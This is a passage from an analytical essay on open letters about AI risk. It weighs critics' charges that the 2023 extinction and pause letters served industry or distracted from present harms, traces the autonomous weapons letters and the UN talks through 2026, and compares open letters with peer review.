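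Warnings may also produce rules that suit large firms. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, made this case against a policy proposal by OpenAI in May 2023, the month of the extinction statement. OpenAI's leaders wanted regulators to spare models below "a significant capability threshold" from burdens such as licences and audits. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, Bryson (2023) argued that this would help OpenAI in two ways. Ordinary AI products would escape the checks that other industries accept, and the heavy rules would fall on anyone close to overtaking OpenAI, which already led and could afford them. Lazar and his co-authors suspected the executives who signed the extinction statement of something similar, and warned against people who sell fire and also expect to be "trusted as the firefighters". Later reporting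 by Tech Policy Press gives the suspicion some support, at least for OpenAI, describing a "deep chasm" between the company's public promises and its record of lobbying.

In defence of the letters, many signatories had no AI to sell. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, pointed to the AI professors who had signed the extinction statement. The industry was also divided. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the rhetoric of "AI doomers" dangerous and unethical, and his colleague Spencer Ante said the pause letter overlooked safety work that companies were already doing. If frightening talk were simply good for business, Meta would have had reason to join in. Swoboda and his co-authors add that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. A company that exaggerates the dangers of its products risks immediate regulation by alarmed politicians.

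These replies work well against an accusation of bad faith, but they do little to answer Bristow and colleagues, who accuse nobody of lying. On their account, talk of extinction makes a company's technology sound powerful, helps it recruit, encourages investment and draws regulators' attention away from copyright, privacy and pay. Sincere academics can have these effects without meaning to. Knowing that a professor owns no shares does not settle whether academics have had them, because that depends on how investors and regulators behaved.

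Motives became even harder to read in July 2026, when AI company employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked for tools to pace AI development. A slower pace could cost their companies money, but it could also hold back rivals who were behind.

### Signing as taking sides

Bristow and her co-authors begin with the pause letter and the criticism it provoked. They think it is mostly wrong to describe this dispute, as people often do, as a fight between two camps. In the stereotype, the "Ethics" camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers and sees the problems as social, while the "Alignment" camp cares about losing control of powerful AI and sees the problems as technical. They argue that members of both supposed camps distrust technology companies, want regulation and support many of the same policies, and that plenty of people fit neither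 description.

The stereotype can still do damage if people act on it. When people's opinions get squeezed into mutually exclusive groups, political scientists call it ideological sorting. As sorting increases, a community loses what Bristow and her co-authors call "surprising validators", people whose agreement with the other side carries weight because nobody expected it. Members who hold mixed views may keep quiet because they think they are alone. A letter may therefore help to cause the same silence that supporters hope it will break.

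A letter encourages sorting people into camps because a person can only sign it or not. The March 2023 reply to the pause letter expressed concerns that Gary Marcus shared, about misinformation and about hype in the letter. But he had signed the letter, which put him publicly on the opposite side from the reply. A few days later Marcus asked on Twitter whether someone who doubted that robots would take over, but feared misinformation, counted as a "doomer". Weiss-Blatt responded with a list of criteria, which eventually numbered seven, and ruled that Marcus did not qualify, while Eliezer Yudkowsky met all seven.

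Bristow and her co-authors date the division to several years before 2023, so letters did not create it. They blame press coverage and social media posts, as well as letters, for making it more visible. Their examples of efforts to bridge it include some letters, such as one that asked for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI and one that asked for legal protection for independent testers of AI systems. People could support either of these narrow demands whatever they thought about extinction. Even the pause letter brought Marcus and Bengio together after years of argument. The charge applies much more to letters that ask people to endorse a whole picture of the future than to letters that ask for a particular rule.

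### The distraction claim, step by step

Much of the criticism relies on the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. Swoboda and his six co-authors, most of them philosophers, found that critics had made this claim mainly in the press and seldom in academic work. They wrote it out as an argument so they could test it. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the test comes partly from an organisation being criticised.

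1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks. And it leads politicians to concentrate their laws on future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
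3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but both need evidence. For each of the four effects, the authors asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

| Supposed effect | Is it happening? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
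|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; money can go to both kinds of problem |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly; academics, politicians and others take part too | Their existing power and money explain it better | It could, but executives in many industries resist regulation |
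| Companies frame debate around future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to prefer other strategies, such as restricting what staff can disclose | It could, if they also played down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent US measures deal with deepfakes, bias and fraud | California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks | It could in principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction is possible. Their version of the argument is too easy to refute because it requires a critic to show all four effects, when one would be enough if it were large and caused by talk of existential risk. Their political evidence is also mostly American. They accept that Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 emphasised existential risk, but say international meetings naturally deal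 with global problems.

A larger difficulty is that we don't know how much attention present harms would have received without the letters. The letters distracted people if those harms received less attention than they would have otherwise. Swoboda and his colleagues cite evidence that searches and funding for AI ethics held steady or grew in 2023, but this only compares attention before and after the letters. Suppose interest in biased algorithms rose from 100 to 150 after the letters, but the arrival of ChatGPT alone would have raised it to 200. The letters would then have made interest a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been, even though it rose. Experiments that show warnings of catastrophe to only some participants come closer to measuring what happens without the warnings. The critics lack this comparison too. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that science-fiction worries had "sucked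 up the oxygen and diverted resources", but gave no figures.

The second premise also depends on what people are competing for. Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that nobody can worry about two things at once, and pointed out that one worry can lead to the other. Someone who studies how language models might help a terrorist build a weapon is studying both a current product and a possible catastrophe. But if a parliamentary committee has only six hours for hearings, the time it spends on one subject leaves less for the other.

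Even if the distraction argument is sound, it does not show that people should stop warning about extinction. A critic would also have to show that the attention that present harms lose matters more than the protection gained against a catastrophe, and no study of newspapers or search data can show that. Price and Connelly's rule is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggest commercial aviation as a very rough guide to the most risk anyone should accept from AI that threatens the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight.

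Taken literally, the rule can justify almost anything. NASA engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the chance of losing a shuttle was about one in 100. For a crew of seven, that is an expected loss of 0.07 lives per launch. A disaster that killed eight billion people would have the same expected loss at a probability of about one in 114 billion, which nobody can tell from zero. The two sides really do disagree here. One thinks a danger this large deserves attention even if its probability is a guess, while the other doesn't want guessed dangers to compete for attention with harms people can already count.

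### What closing the debate would look like

Distortion is hard to detect because nobody knows how the debate would have gone without the letters. If letters had closed the debate, the signs should be easier to see. Editors would turn critics away, reporters would stop calling them, or ministers would answer the famous letter and ignore the rest.

Opposing views still received coverage after the 2023 open letters on AI risk. Reuters reported the objections to the pause letter, and within three months *Nature* had sided with the critics. The British Computer Society (BCS), the UK's professional body for computing, then organised a letter making the opposite case. It began collecting signatures on 7 June, about a week after the extinction statement, and published the letter in July with more than 1,370 names, including Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford. The signatories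 declared that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity" and would do a great deal of good if people chose wisely how to develop and use it. The BBC and Fortune (2023) covered the letter.

This letter is good evidence against the claim that open letters close debate, and some evidence for the complaint about how they frame it. Its organisers set out to counter "AI doom", so they too were arguing about whether AI threatens humanity. The letter's three sentences call for "high-quality, ethical, inclusive AI" but do not name any present harm. The charge of self-interest could also apply. According to BCS, its chief executive wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI, and a professional body for computing would stand to gain from that.

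Letters about present harms attracted less notice. Belgian academics published one on 31 March 2023, the same day as the reply from Gebru and her co-authors. They were responding to the death by suicide of a Belgian man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot, and they warned that society was not ready for AI that manipulates people's emotions. Three days later, 63 artists, creators and other residents of Canada wrote to François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Attard-Frost (2023) described the grievances behind their letter in *Generative AI Systems*, a brief to a parliamentary committee. One Toronto artist had found that AI systems had used as many as 300 of his copyrighted works, and an AI platform had run a contest to imitate him. The government had also drafted the bill without adequately consulting people like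 him.

An article in The Conversation complained that this letter and another from civil liberties groups had received less attention than the pause letter, which Champagne had responded to on Twitter. Its author also feared that ministers would use long-term risks as a reason to rush the bill through. That month, 75 AI researchers and startups asked Parliament to pass the bill within weeks, according to Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023).

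Canada comes closest to showing one letter crowding out others, but the evidence is thin. The Conversation article doesn't count news stories. The artists' letter had 63 signatories, none of them world-famous, and concerned a national bill, so it might have drawn little attention in any week. The government had also introduced the bill in June 2022, nine months before the pause letter. Critics continued to get coverage. In September 2023, Global News, a national broadcaster, reported on another letter to Champagne, from 45 civil society organisations, experts and academics (International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach*, 2023). The bill was not rushed into law, and it died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025 (Attard-Frost, *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, 2025).

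The closest thing to a call to drop a subject in 2023 was an editorial in *Nature* whose headline began "Stop talking". Price and Connelly called it "inappropriate and irresponsible" for such an influential journal to dismiss the risks as fearmongering. Like the open letters, the editorial did not close the debate.

### Where the critics stand now

It is hard to find a 2023 critic who has publicly changed their mind. The closest case is Ann-Katrien Oimann, who made the distraction charge that year and co-authored Swoboda's 2025 paper, but a joint paper is weak evidence of what any one author believes. LeCun had not softened his position by October 2026.

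Open letters are still accused of serving the AI industry's interests. In July 2026 the political scientist Dave Karpf made this criticism of the economists' letter, which 16 Nobel laureates had signed. He accepted that AI had become far more capable, but he thought the industry needed a steady supply of stories about an imminent future. In his view, the letter provided one by combining an urgent title and famous names with a text so bland that hardly any economist could object. He described it as "a request for research funding". Karpf also wrote that several of the laureates were sceptics, but he did not name them. Even if he is right, their signatures are little evidence that they changed their minds, since a sceptic could agree with every line.

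The letters have changed more visibly than the critics have. In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors asked for transparency about training data and for companies to be held responsible for what their systems produce. By 2026, organisers and signatories of the letters were asking for independent evaluators inside AI companies and criminal liability for executives.

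## The dispute over the autonomous weapons letters

The letters about autonomous weapons let readers follow one demand for more than eleven years. AI and robotics researchers called for a ban in July 2015, and critics answered them within days. Governments had begun discussing such weapons at the United Nations (UN) in 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue until 2028.

### The argument for a ban

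The signatories of the 2015 weapons letter gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet pre-set criteria and kills them. They did not count cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones as autonomous, because people choose all the targets. Their argument had six steps:

1. Such weapons will be feasible within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
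3. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply.
4. Cheap weapons will reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords.
5. These buyers will find them ideal for assassinations, for subduing populations and for killing a particular ethnic group, so the race would be bad for humanity.
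6. Governments should therefore prevent the race by banning offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

The signatories also did not want colleagues who built such weapons to "tarnish their field" and provoke a backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI.

The 2015 letter acknowledged that machines could spare the lives of the owner's soldiers, and that this might make it easier to start a war. It set both points aside to focus on what it called the key question, whether to start an arms race at all. It also left out a premise that the sixth step of its argument needs, that governments would keep to a ban. Instead, it cited earlier treaties, such as those against chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Most critics objected either to setting the two points aside or to the missing premise.

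### What changed in 2017 and 2018

In December 2016, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary devices, agreed to set up a formal group of experts on autonomous weapons. The group was due to meet in August 2017, but the meeting was postponed to November because some states had not paid their dues. The company founders published their letter during this delay. They welcomed the group, offered it technical advice from their engineers, and asked it to find ways to prevent an arms race. According to the press release from the Future of Life Institute, AI and robotics companies had never before taken a joint stance on the issue. Only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban.

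The founders' letter stopped short of calling for a ban, but the Guardian and the Washington Post both ran headlines about a "ban". In *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, Simonite (2017) called these headlines misleading. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the letter's vague wording as a sign that the signatories agreed on the danger but not on the solution. He wrote in The Cipher Brief that anyone following the news might think momentum was building towards a ban, but that a careful reading of the letter suggested otherwise.

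The July 2018 pledge, which the Future of Life Institute also organised, was a promise rather than a request. CHAI's *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018) lists 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals who promised never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons. Signatories can keep that promise without waiting for any government. But the pledge has no means of enforcement, and a company that wants to sell such weapons can decline to sign.

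### Would robots kill fewer civilians?

Evan Ackerman, who covers robotics for IEEE Spectrum, published an article against the ban in the week the 2015 letter came out. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes much of it. Ackerman thought robots could become at least as good as soldiers at recognising enemy combatants, because armies already have rules for deciding when to fire. He thought a robot with the right sensors could answer the questions involved, such as whether the target has a weapon and whether it is pointing at you. He compared armed robots to self-driving cars, which would be worth using even if they were only 5% safer than human drivers. If robots could reduce casualties, he asked, "aren't we then ethically obligated to develop them?"

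CNAS's *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015) made this case more carefully, arguing that machines do not get tired or suffer combat stress, and that commanders could restrict them to a short period, to places without civilians, or to targeting military hardware. Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015) reported that Arkin, a roboticist, was "not averse to a ban" but wanted research to continue because such systems might reduce civilian casualties.

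Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh replied to Ackerman together in IEEE Spectrum a few days later. They thought his argument was inconsistent because he assumed both that trained soldiers from law-abiding countries break the rules of war so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists would never use robots to break those rules.

Other signatories doubted that robots could follow the rules at all. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who signed the letter, wrote in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (2015) that a legitimate target under the laws of war is someone who is engaged in combat and poses an imminent threat. She thought nobody could define such a person clearly enough for a machine, though an incoming missile could be defined that clearly. A shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves would pass Ackerman's first test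 even though he is not engaged in combat.

Even if Ackerman was right about individual robots, total deaths would also depend on how often governments used them. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each operation, but governments launched three times as many operations because they no longer risked their own soldiers, civilian deaths would rise by half. Nobody in the exchange had evidence for either number. CNAS's proposed restrictions might work well for a navy that uses such weapons only underwater, but they would not restrain a warlord who bought a copy of one.

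### Would a ban hold?

Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marines commando, accepted that the world would be better if autonomous weapons never existed. But he argued in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* that a ban is justified only if rivals and enemies keep to it too. He thought compliance was plausible for advanced weapons, which need visible industries and test programmes, but not for "the kind you can build in your basement". The signatories had compared autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov. Simpson thought that if the officials who armed the US infantry in the late 1940s had seen such a rifle coming, they would have been right to develop their own. He wanted governments to regulate autonomous weapons and put serious effort into arms control.

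This means the third step of the signatories' argument undermines the sixth, because a weapon that is cheap and easy to make is also hard to ban. At least one signatory, the Brazilian researcher Paulo Santos, agreed. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, he wrote that any intelligent robotics laboratory could build a robot that fires at anything that moves, within weeks and on a modest budget, though it would get stuck at the first stairway. He expected a ban to drive such work underground. Santos had signed "as a pacifist" who would support a ban on any weapon, but he thought strict rules and case-by-case monitoring were more realistic.

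Walsh replied to objections like these in The Conversation, arguing that a ban can be worth having even if some people break it. Landmines were already in use when governments banned them, and 46 million have since been destroyed. China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before the UN banned them, and no army was using them in Syria. He thought stigma had limited a weapon's use even where countries had broken a ban or refused to join it.

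Landmines are the best of these comparisons, because they are cheap and armies find them useful. They have become a weaker example since Walsh wrote, because in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. Scharre gave older examples of failed weapons controls, from a twelfth-century pope's ban on crossbows to early attempts to regulate submarines. He also listed successes, and thought that the outcome depended on how available, dangerous and useful a weapon was. If the signatories were right about autonomous weapons, they rank high on all three, so the case for a ban would be strong but states would also be strongly tempted to break it.

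### What would a ban cover?

Jai Galliott, an Australian researcher on military robots, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". He had supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in its early days but had since changed his mind. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) gave four arguments, and Walsh answered each.

| Galliott's claim | His reason | Walsh's reply |
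|---|---|---|
| No robot can really kill without human intervention | Programmers, engineers and commanders all play a part | A sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas has a mode in which it identifies and kills targets by itself |
| Armed forces already have such weapons | Guns that protect ships from missiles can find and destroy targets automatically, and nobody objects | Those guns are defensive, and the letter calls for a ban only on offensive weapons |
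| The real fear is of sentient robots | Machines that truly think will never exist | The letter does not discuss sentience, and stupid machines would be bad enough |
| UN bans are virtually useless | People still lose legs to newly laid mines | Bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers have worked |

In the first exchange, Galliott was asking who is responsible for a killing, while Walsh was asking whether anyone approves the shot. Both can be right, since a commander who switches on a sentry gun is responsible for what it does but does not choose whom it shoots.

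Walsh's reply about sentience is accurate, but the signatories did not all fear the same thing. George Dvorsky, who wrote the Gizmodo article and had signed the letter, worried about AI systems of "greater-than-human intelligence" trying to outwit each other in war. Such systems would be far more advanced than an armed quadcopter, and his concern gives Galliott's suspicion a little support.

The reply about ships' guns depends on the word "offensive", and Simpson thought that word could not separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. An army attacked by a swarm of small armed drones would need its own swarm, and he considered it "a matter of detail" whether the software picked out machines or people. If so, a country could build a swarm for defence and later change its targets.

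Scharre saw a problem of definition in the whole subject. Armies have used munitions that home in on a target since the Second World War, and automation has entered weapons gradually, as it has cars. Governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. At the UN talks in 2015, some participants said existing systems qualified, while Britain said autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist. Scharre thought the qualifiers "offensive" and "meaningful human control" added to the problem.

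Heather Roff, a political scientist who had helped draft the 2015 letter, was by then working on that problem. With funding from the Future of Life Institute, she compiled a database of how existing weapons use automation, which Scharre cited to support his argument. Roff also wrote in the Bulletin's debate that the question was not whether to ban or regulate but "how best to do both". Scharre acknowledged that the difference might be partly semantic. He expected supporters of a ban to claim victory if a treaty outlawed some kinds of autonomy.

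### A line-by-line critique

The most thorough criticism of the 2015 letter was *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), published in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University, who chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, wrote it with Catherine Tessier of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware. The paper reprints the letter with numbered lines. It opens with Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, whose public stand against nuclear weapons the 2015 signatories seemed to be repeating. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers shared the signatories' unease but did not think science supported the case for a ban.

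Ganascia and his co-authors first objected to the concept of an "autonomous weapon", which can mean a machine that reacts to a set signal, one that steers itself towards a target it recognises, or one that searches an area for a certain kind of target. In the broadest sense, such weapons have existed for years. They thought the real novelty was in how a target is chosen. A soldier aims at a particular thing, while the user of an autonomous weapon writes a rule in advance and the machine fires at whatever fits it. The signatories blurred this distinction by using "AI weapon" and "autonomous weapon" interchangeably, even though a missile can use AI to plan its route and leave the choice of target to a person.

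The signatories shortened the letter's definition, weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", from one in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. The directive describes a weapon that "once activated" needs no "further" intervention by an operator, and it includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The missing words matter to Galliott's point about responsibility because they make clear that somebody switches the weapon on. Scharre had led the working group that produced the directive, according to *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018).

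Ganascia and his co-authors also disputed several of the letter's factual claims:

- **Feasibility.** Existing software could match large objects such as tanks to stored signatures, but could not tell whether civilians were nearby. If people cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war in a photograph, a machine cannot learn to do so from the same photograph. The authors expected such problems to delay the weapons the signatories feared, "perhaps indefinitely".
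- **Use in dirty wars.** They saw no evidence that autonomous weapons would be better than existing ones at killing a particular ethnic group, and doubted that people who wage such wars care much about precision.
- **The spread of the weapons.** If only major powers can afford to develop them, they are unlikely to become cheap quickly. Nuclear weapons started an arms race but stayed in the hands of a few countries.
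- **The historical parallel.** Chemists developed mustard gas and other chemical weapons during the First World War, and many great physicists worked on nuclear weapons. It was public horror at the use of chemical weapons that led to a ban, not scientists.

The first two objections conflict, because a machine's inability to tell fighters from civilians will not deter a warlord who does not care about precision. The objection about cost does not account for how much cheaper it is to copy software than to develop it, though the authors conceded that some weapons might be easy to replicate. They were also wrong that the United States had put a ten-year moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2012. That year's directive required senior officials to approve certain weapons but did not forbid them.

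Their point about history is stronger. If it takes public horror to produce a ban, a letter written before the weapon exists has to persuade governments without that horror. The signatories wrote that chemists and biologists had "broadly supported" treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which can be true even though an earlier generation of chemists made chemical weapons.

Ganascia and his co-authors then asked whether scientists should make such an appeal. They accepted that scientists have a duty to help prevent an arms race, but thought that when scientists speak as a community, their knowledge must "fully" justify the message, or it is only one opinion among others. They wanted researchers to debate the claims among themselves first, especially when colleagues disagree, because the public may otherwise stop trusting scientists' warnings. They also complained that readers could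 not tell who had written the letter and who had only signed it. This was already partly known, because accounts published in 2015 had named Russell and Roff as writers of the letter.

Their standard suits the claim that such weapons are feasible within years, which AI researchers are well placed to judge, but not the claim that an arms race would follow. No scientific result could fully justify a prediction about governments, and Einstein and Bertrand Russell could not have met that standard either when they warned of nuclear war. It would be more practical for signatories to separate what they know as scientists from what they believe about politics. The 2015 letter mixes the two, presenting the claim that an arms race is "virtually inevitable" with as much confidence as the claim that the weapons are feasible "within years".

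### Whether the exchange opened debate

The debate continued after the letter. Within three days, critics had published objections in well-known outlets, and Walsh wrote that he was pleased to read Galliott's, though he disagreed "profoundly". The Bulletin's debate included a drafter of the letter, a signatory with doubts about a ban, and Monika Chansoria, an Indian security analyst who opposed one. Communications of the ACM, a leading magazine for computer scientists, also covered the subject and called it timely after the letter.

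The argument also became more precise, at least between a few people. In November 2017, campaigners including Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones fly at people's heads and explode. Scharre called it "very much science fiction", according to CNAS (2017), and its makers answered him point by point. In a reply excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but still had "major disagreements" about how the technology would play out. He thought those disagreements were as much about politics and institutions as about engineering. The critics and defenders of the pause letter made less progress, since they often disagreed about what the technology could do.

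The general public got a cruder version of the debate. Suchman complained of "endless screen shots" from a *Terminator* film and constant mentions of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, when the real news was how many computer scientists had signed. Ganascia and his co-authors thought the term "killer robot" hindered ethical discussion. By 2015, Arkin had been part of the debate for almost ten years, and Galliott had already switched sides. The letter brought more people into the debate, but there is little sign that it changed the minds of those already involved.

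### The UN talks

The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, and their expert group has met since November 2017. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and a few others kept the talks from moving on to drafting a ban.

Supporters of a treaty therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to consultations in New York. In November 2025 its disarmament committee backed another by 156 votes to 5, with the United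 States and Russia among those opposed.

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. By November 2026 they had not started negotiating one. The CCW, which now has 128 members, held a review conference in Geneva that month, where Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

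*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but he gives the wording at each stage.

| Stage | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
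| About 2:00 on Saturday morning | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

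### Autonomous weapons in war

Some forces reportedly used autonomous weapons while the talks were still under way. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones in 2020 that could attack targets without a data link to an operator, though the panel did not say that the drones had killed anyone. ABC News reported in November 2026 that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently had been deployed in a few cases but were not yet widely used.

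The signatories were therefore roughly right that such weapons were years away, and the prediction that technical problems might delay them indefinitely looks wrong. This does not mean that anyone has solved the problem of telling fighters from civilians. Looking back, Russell (2022) called the focus on this risk of accidental targeting "a strategic mistake", though it had helped to start the UN talks. The 2015 letter had instead stressed what would happen once the weapons became cheap and common. That prediction remains unproven. Scharre wrote in 2018 that several non-state groups had launched mass drone attacks within a few weeks, but those drones did not necessarily pick their own targets.

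### The letters and the Campaign

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in 2013. By the time the researchers published their letter in 2015, the CCW had put autonomous weapons on its agenda and held two expert meetings. Russell traced the first meeting to concerns raised in a 2013 UN report and by Human Rights Watch, a member of the Campaign. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, another campaign group. The letters therefore did not start the talks or introduce their central idea. The Campaign's demand was also broader, covering all fully autonomous weapons and not only offensive ones.

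The researchers added credibility because they understood the technology. Tegmark said in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* that "the AI experts who are building the technology" were saying they wanted nothing to do with such weapons. The Campaign put copies of both letters on its website. But experts could also reach diplomats without an open letter. In April 2015, three months before the first letter came out, Russell told delegates in Geneva that AI researchers were starting to see autonomous weapons as a threat to their field's reputation.

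The European Parliament made the clearest official use of the letters. Its resolution of 12 September 2018 called for international negotiations on a ban and cited the 2015 letter, the 2017 letter and the 2018 pledge. The vote was 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. The Future of Life Institute's *European Parliament passes resolution supporting a ban on killer robots* reported the citations under the heading "Scientists' Voices Are Heard". But the Parliament had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in February 2014, in a resolution on armed drones, so the letters gave its members more authority to cite for a position they already held.

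It is harder to say whether the 2015 letter helped bring about the expert group. Governments agreed to create the group 17 months after the letter, but by then they had held three years of meetings, with the Campaign pressing them throughout. The letter and the Campaign also shared people. Suchman, for example, signed the letter and argued publicly for the same ban as the Campaign.

The letters were least useful on the disagreements that blocked a treaty in 2026. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules. AI researchers can tell diplomats what a drone will soon be able to do, but that does not settle the legal argument or how much military freedom a government is willing to give up.

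## Letters compared with peer-reviewed papers and surveys of experts

Ganascia, Tessier and Powers wanted researchers to debate the claims of the 2015 weapons letter among themselves before anyone presented them to the public. Scientists already have a process for this in peer review. A journal editor sends a submitted paper to referees, usually two or three researchers in the same field, who look for mistakes and ask for changes before the editor decides whether to publish. The organiser of an open letter needs only a text and people willing to sign it. People use surveys to find out what most researchers think, since neither papers nor open letters show this.

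### What referees can and cannot check

Researchers who publish a peer-reviewed paper have to describe what they did, report their data and cite earlier work, so that a sceptical reader can check how they reached their conclusions. If someone finds an error after publication, the journal can print a correction or retract the paper. An open letter is much harder to correct, because the signatories endorsed particular words and an organiser who changed a sentence would have to ask all of them again. When critics attacked the wording of the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered them on a separate page and did not change the letter.

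Peer review also fails, and open letters have sometimes corrected its mistakes. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study of about 96,000 Covid patients, which reported more deaths among those who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. The World Health Organization then suspended part of a drug trial. Within a week, more than 100 researchers had signed an open letter to the study's authors and the journal. They pointed out, among other problems, that the study included more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded. The company that supplied the data refused to let auditors see it, and three of the four authors retracted the paper on 4 June. The signatories succeeded because, like good referees, they made claims that anyone could check.

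Review also takes time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023, but the journal version did not appear until 2025, after several generations of new models had come out. Like most AI researchers, they avoided the wait by posting a preprint, a version not yet approved by referees. The pause letter appeared in the same month as GPT-4, the model that prompted it. No journal could have published it that quickly, and peer review might well have delayed its call for a six-month pause by more than six months.

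Peer review usually checks a paper's findings but not the policies it recommends. Referees can judge whether a survey's sample was chosen fairly or whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but they have no method for establishing that a pause should last six months instead of two, or that the risk of losing control of AI outweighs the benefit of getting a new medicine sooner.

### Four texts about AI risk

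Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark set out the reasons for the research priorities letter of January 2015 in an accompanying twelve-page document. They sorted the technical problems under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification ("Did I build the system right?"), and validity means checking that the specification is what people wanted ("Did I build the right system?"). Security concerns tampering by outsiders, and control concerns whether people can still fix a system once it is running. On legal questions, they wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than be thanked for the lives saved.

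*AI Magazine*, the quarterly of the main American association of AI researchers, published "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" in its winter 2015 issue, nearly a year after the open letter it accompanied, and printed the letter alongside it. Keeping the two separate was sensible because people could endorse a short request without vouching for a twelve-page paper, and anyone who doubted the request could read the paper and follow its references. This worked partly because the signatories asked for so little. A list of unsolved problems is a good argument for more research, but it would not have been enough to justify a ban.

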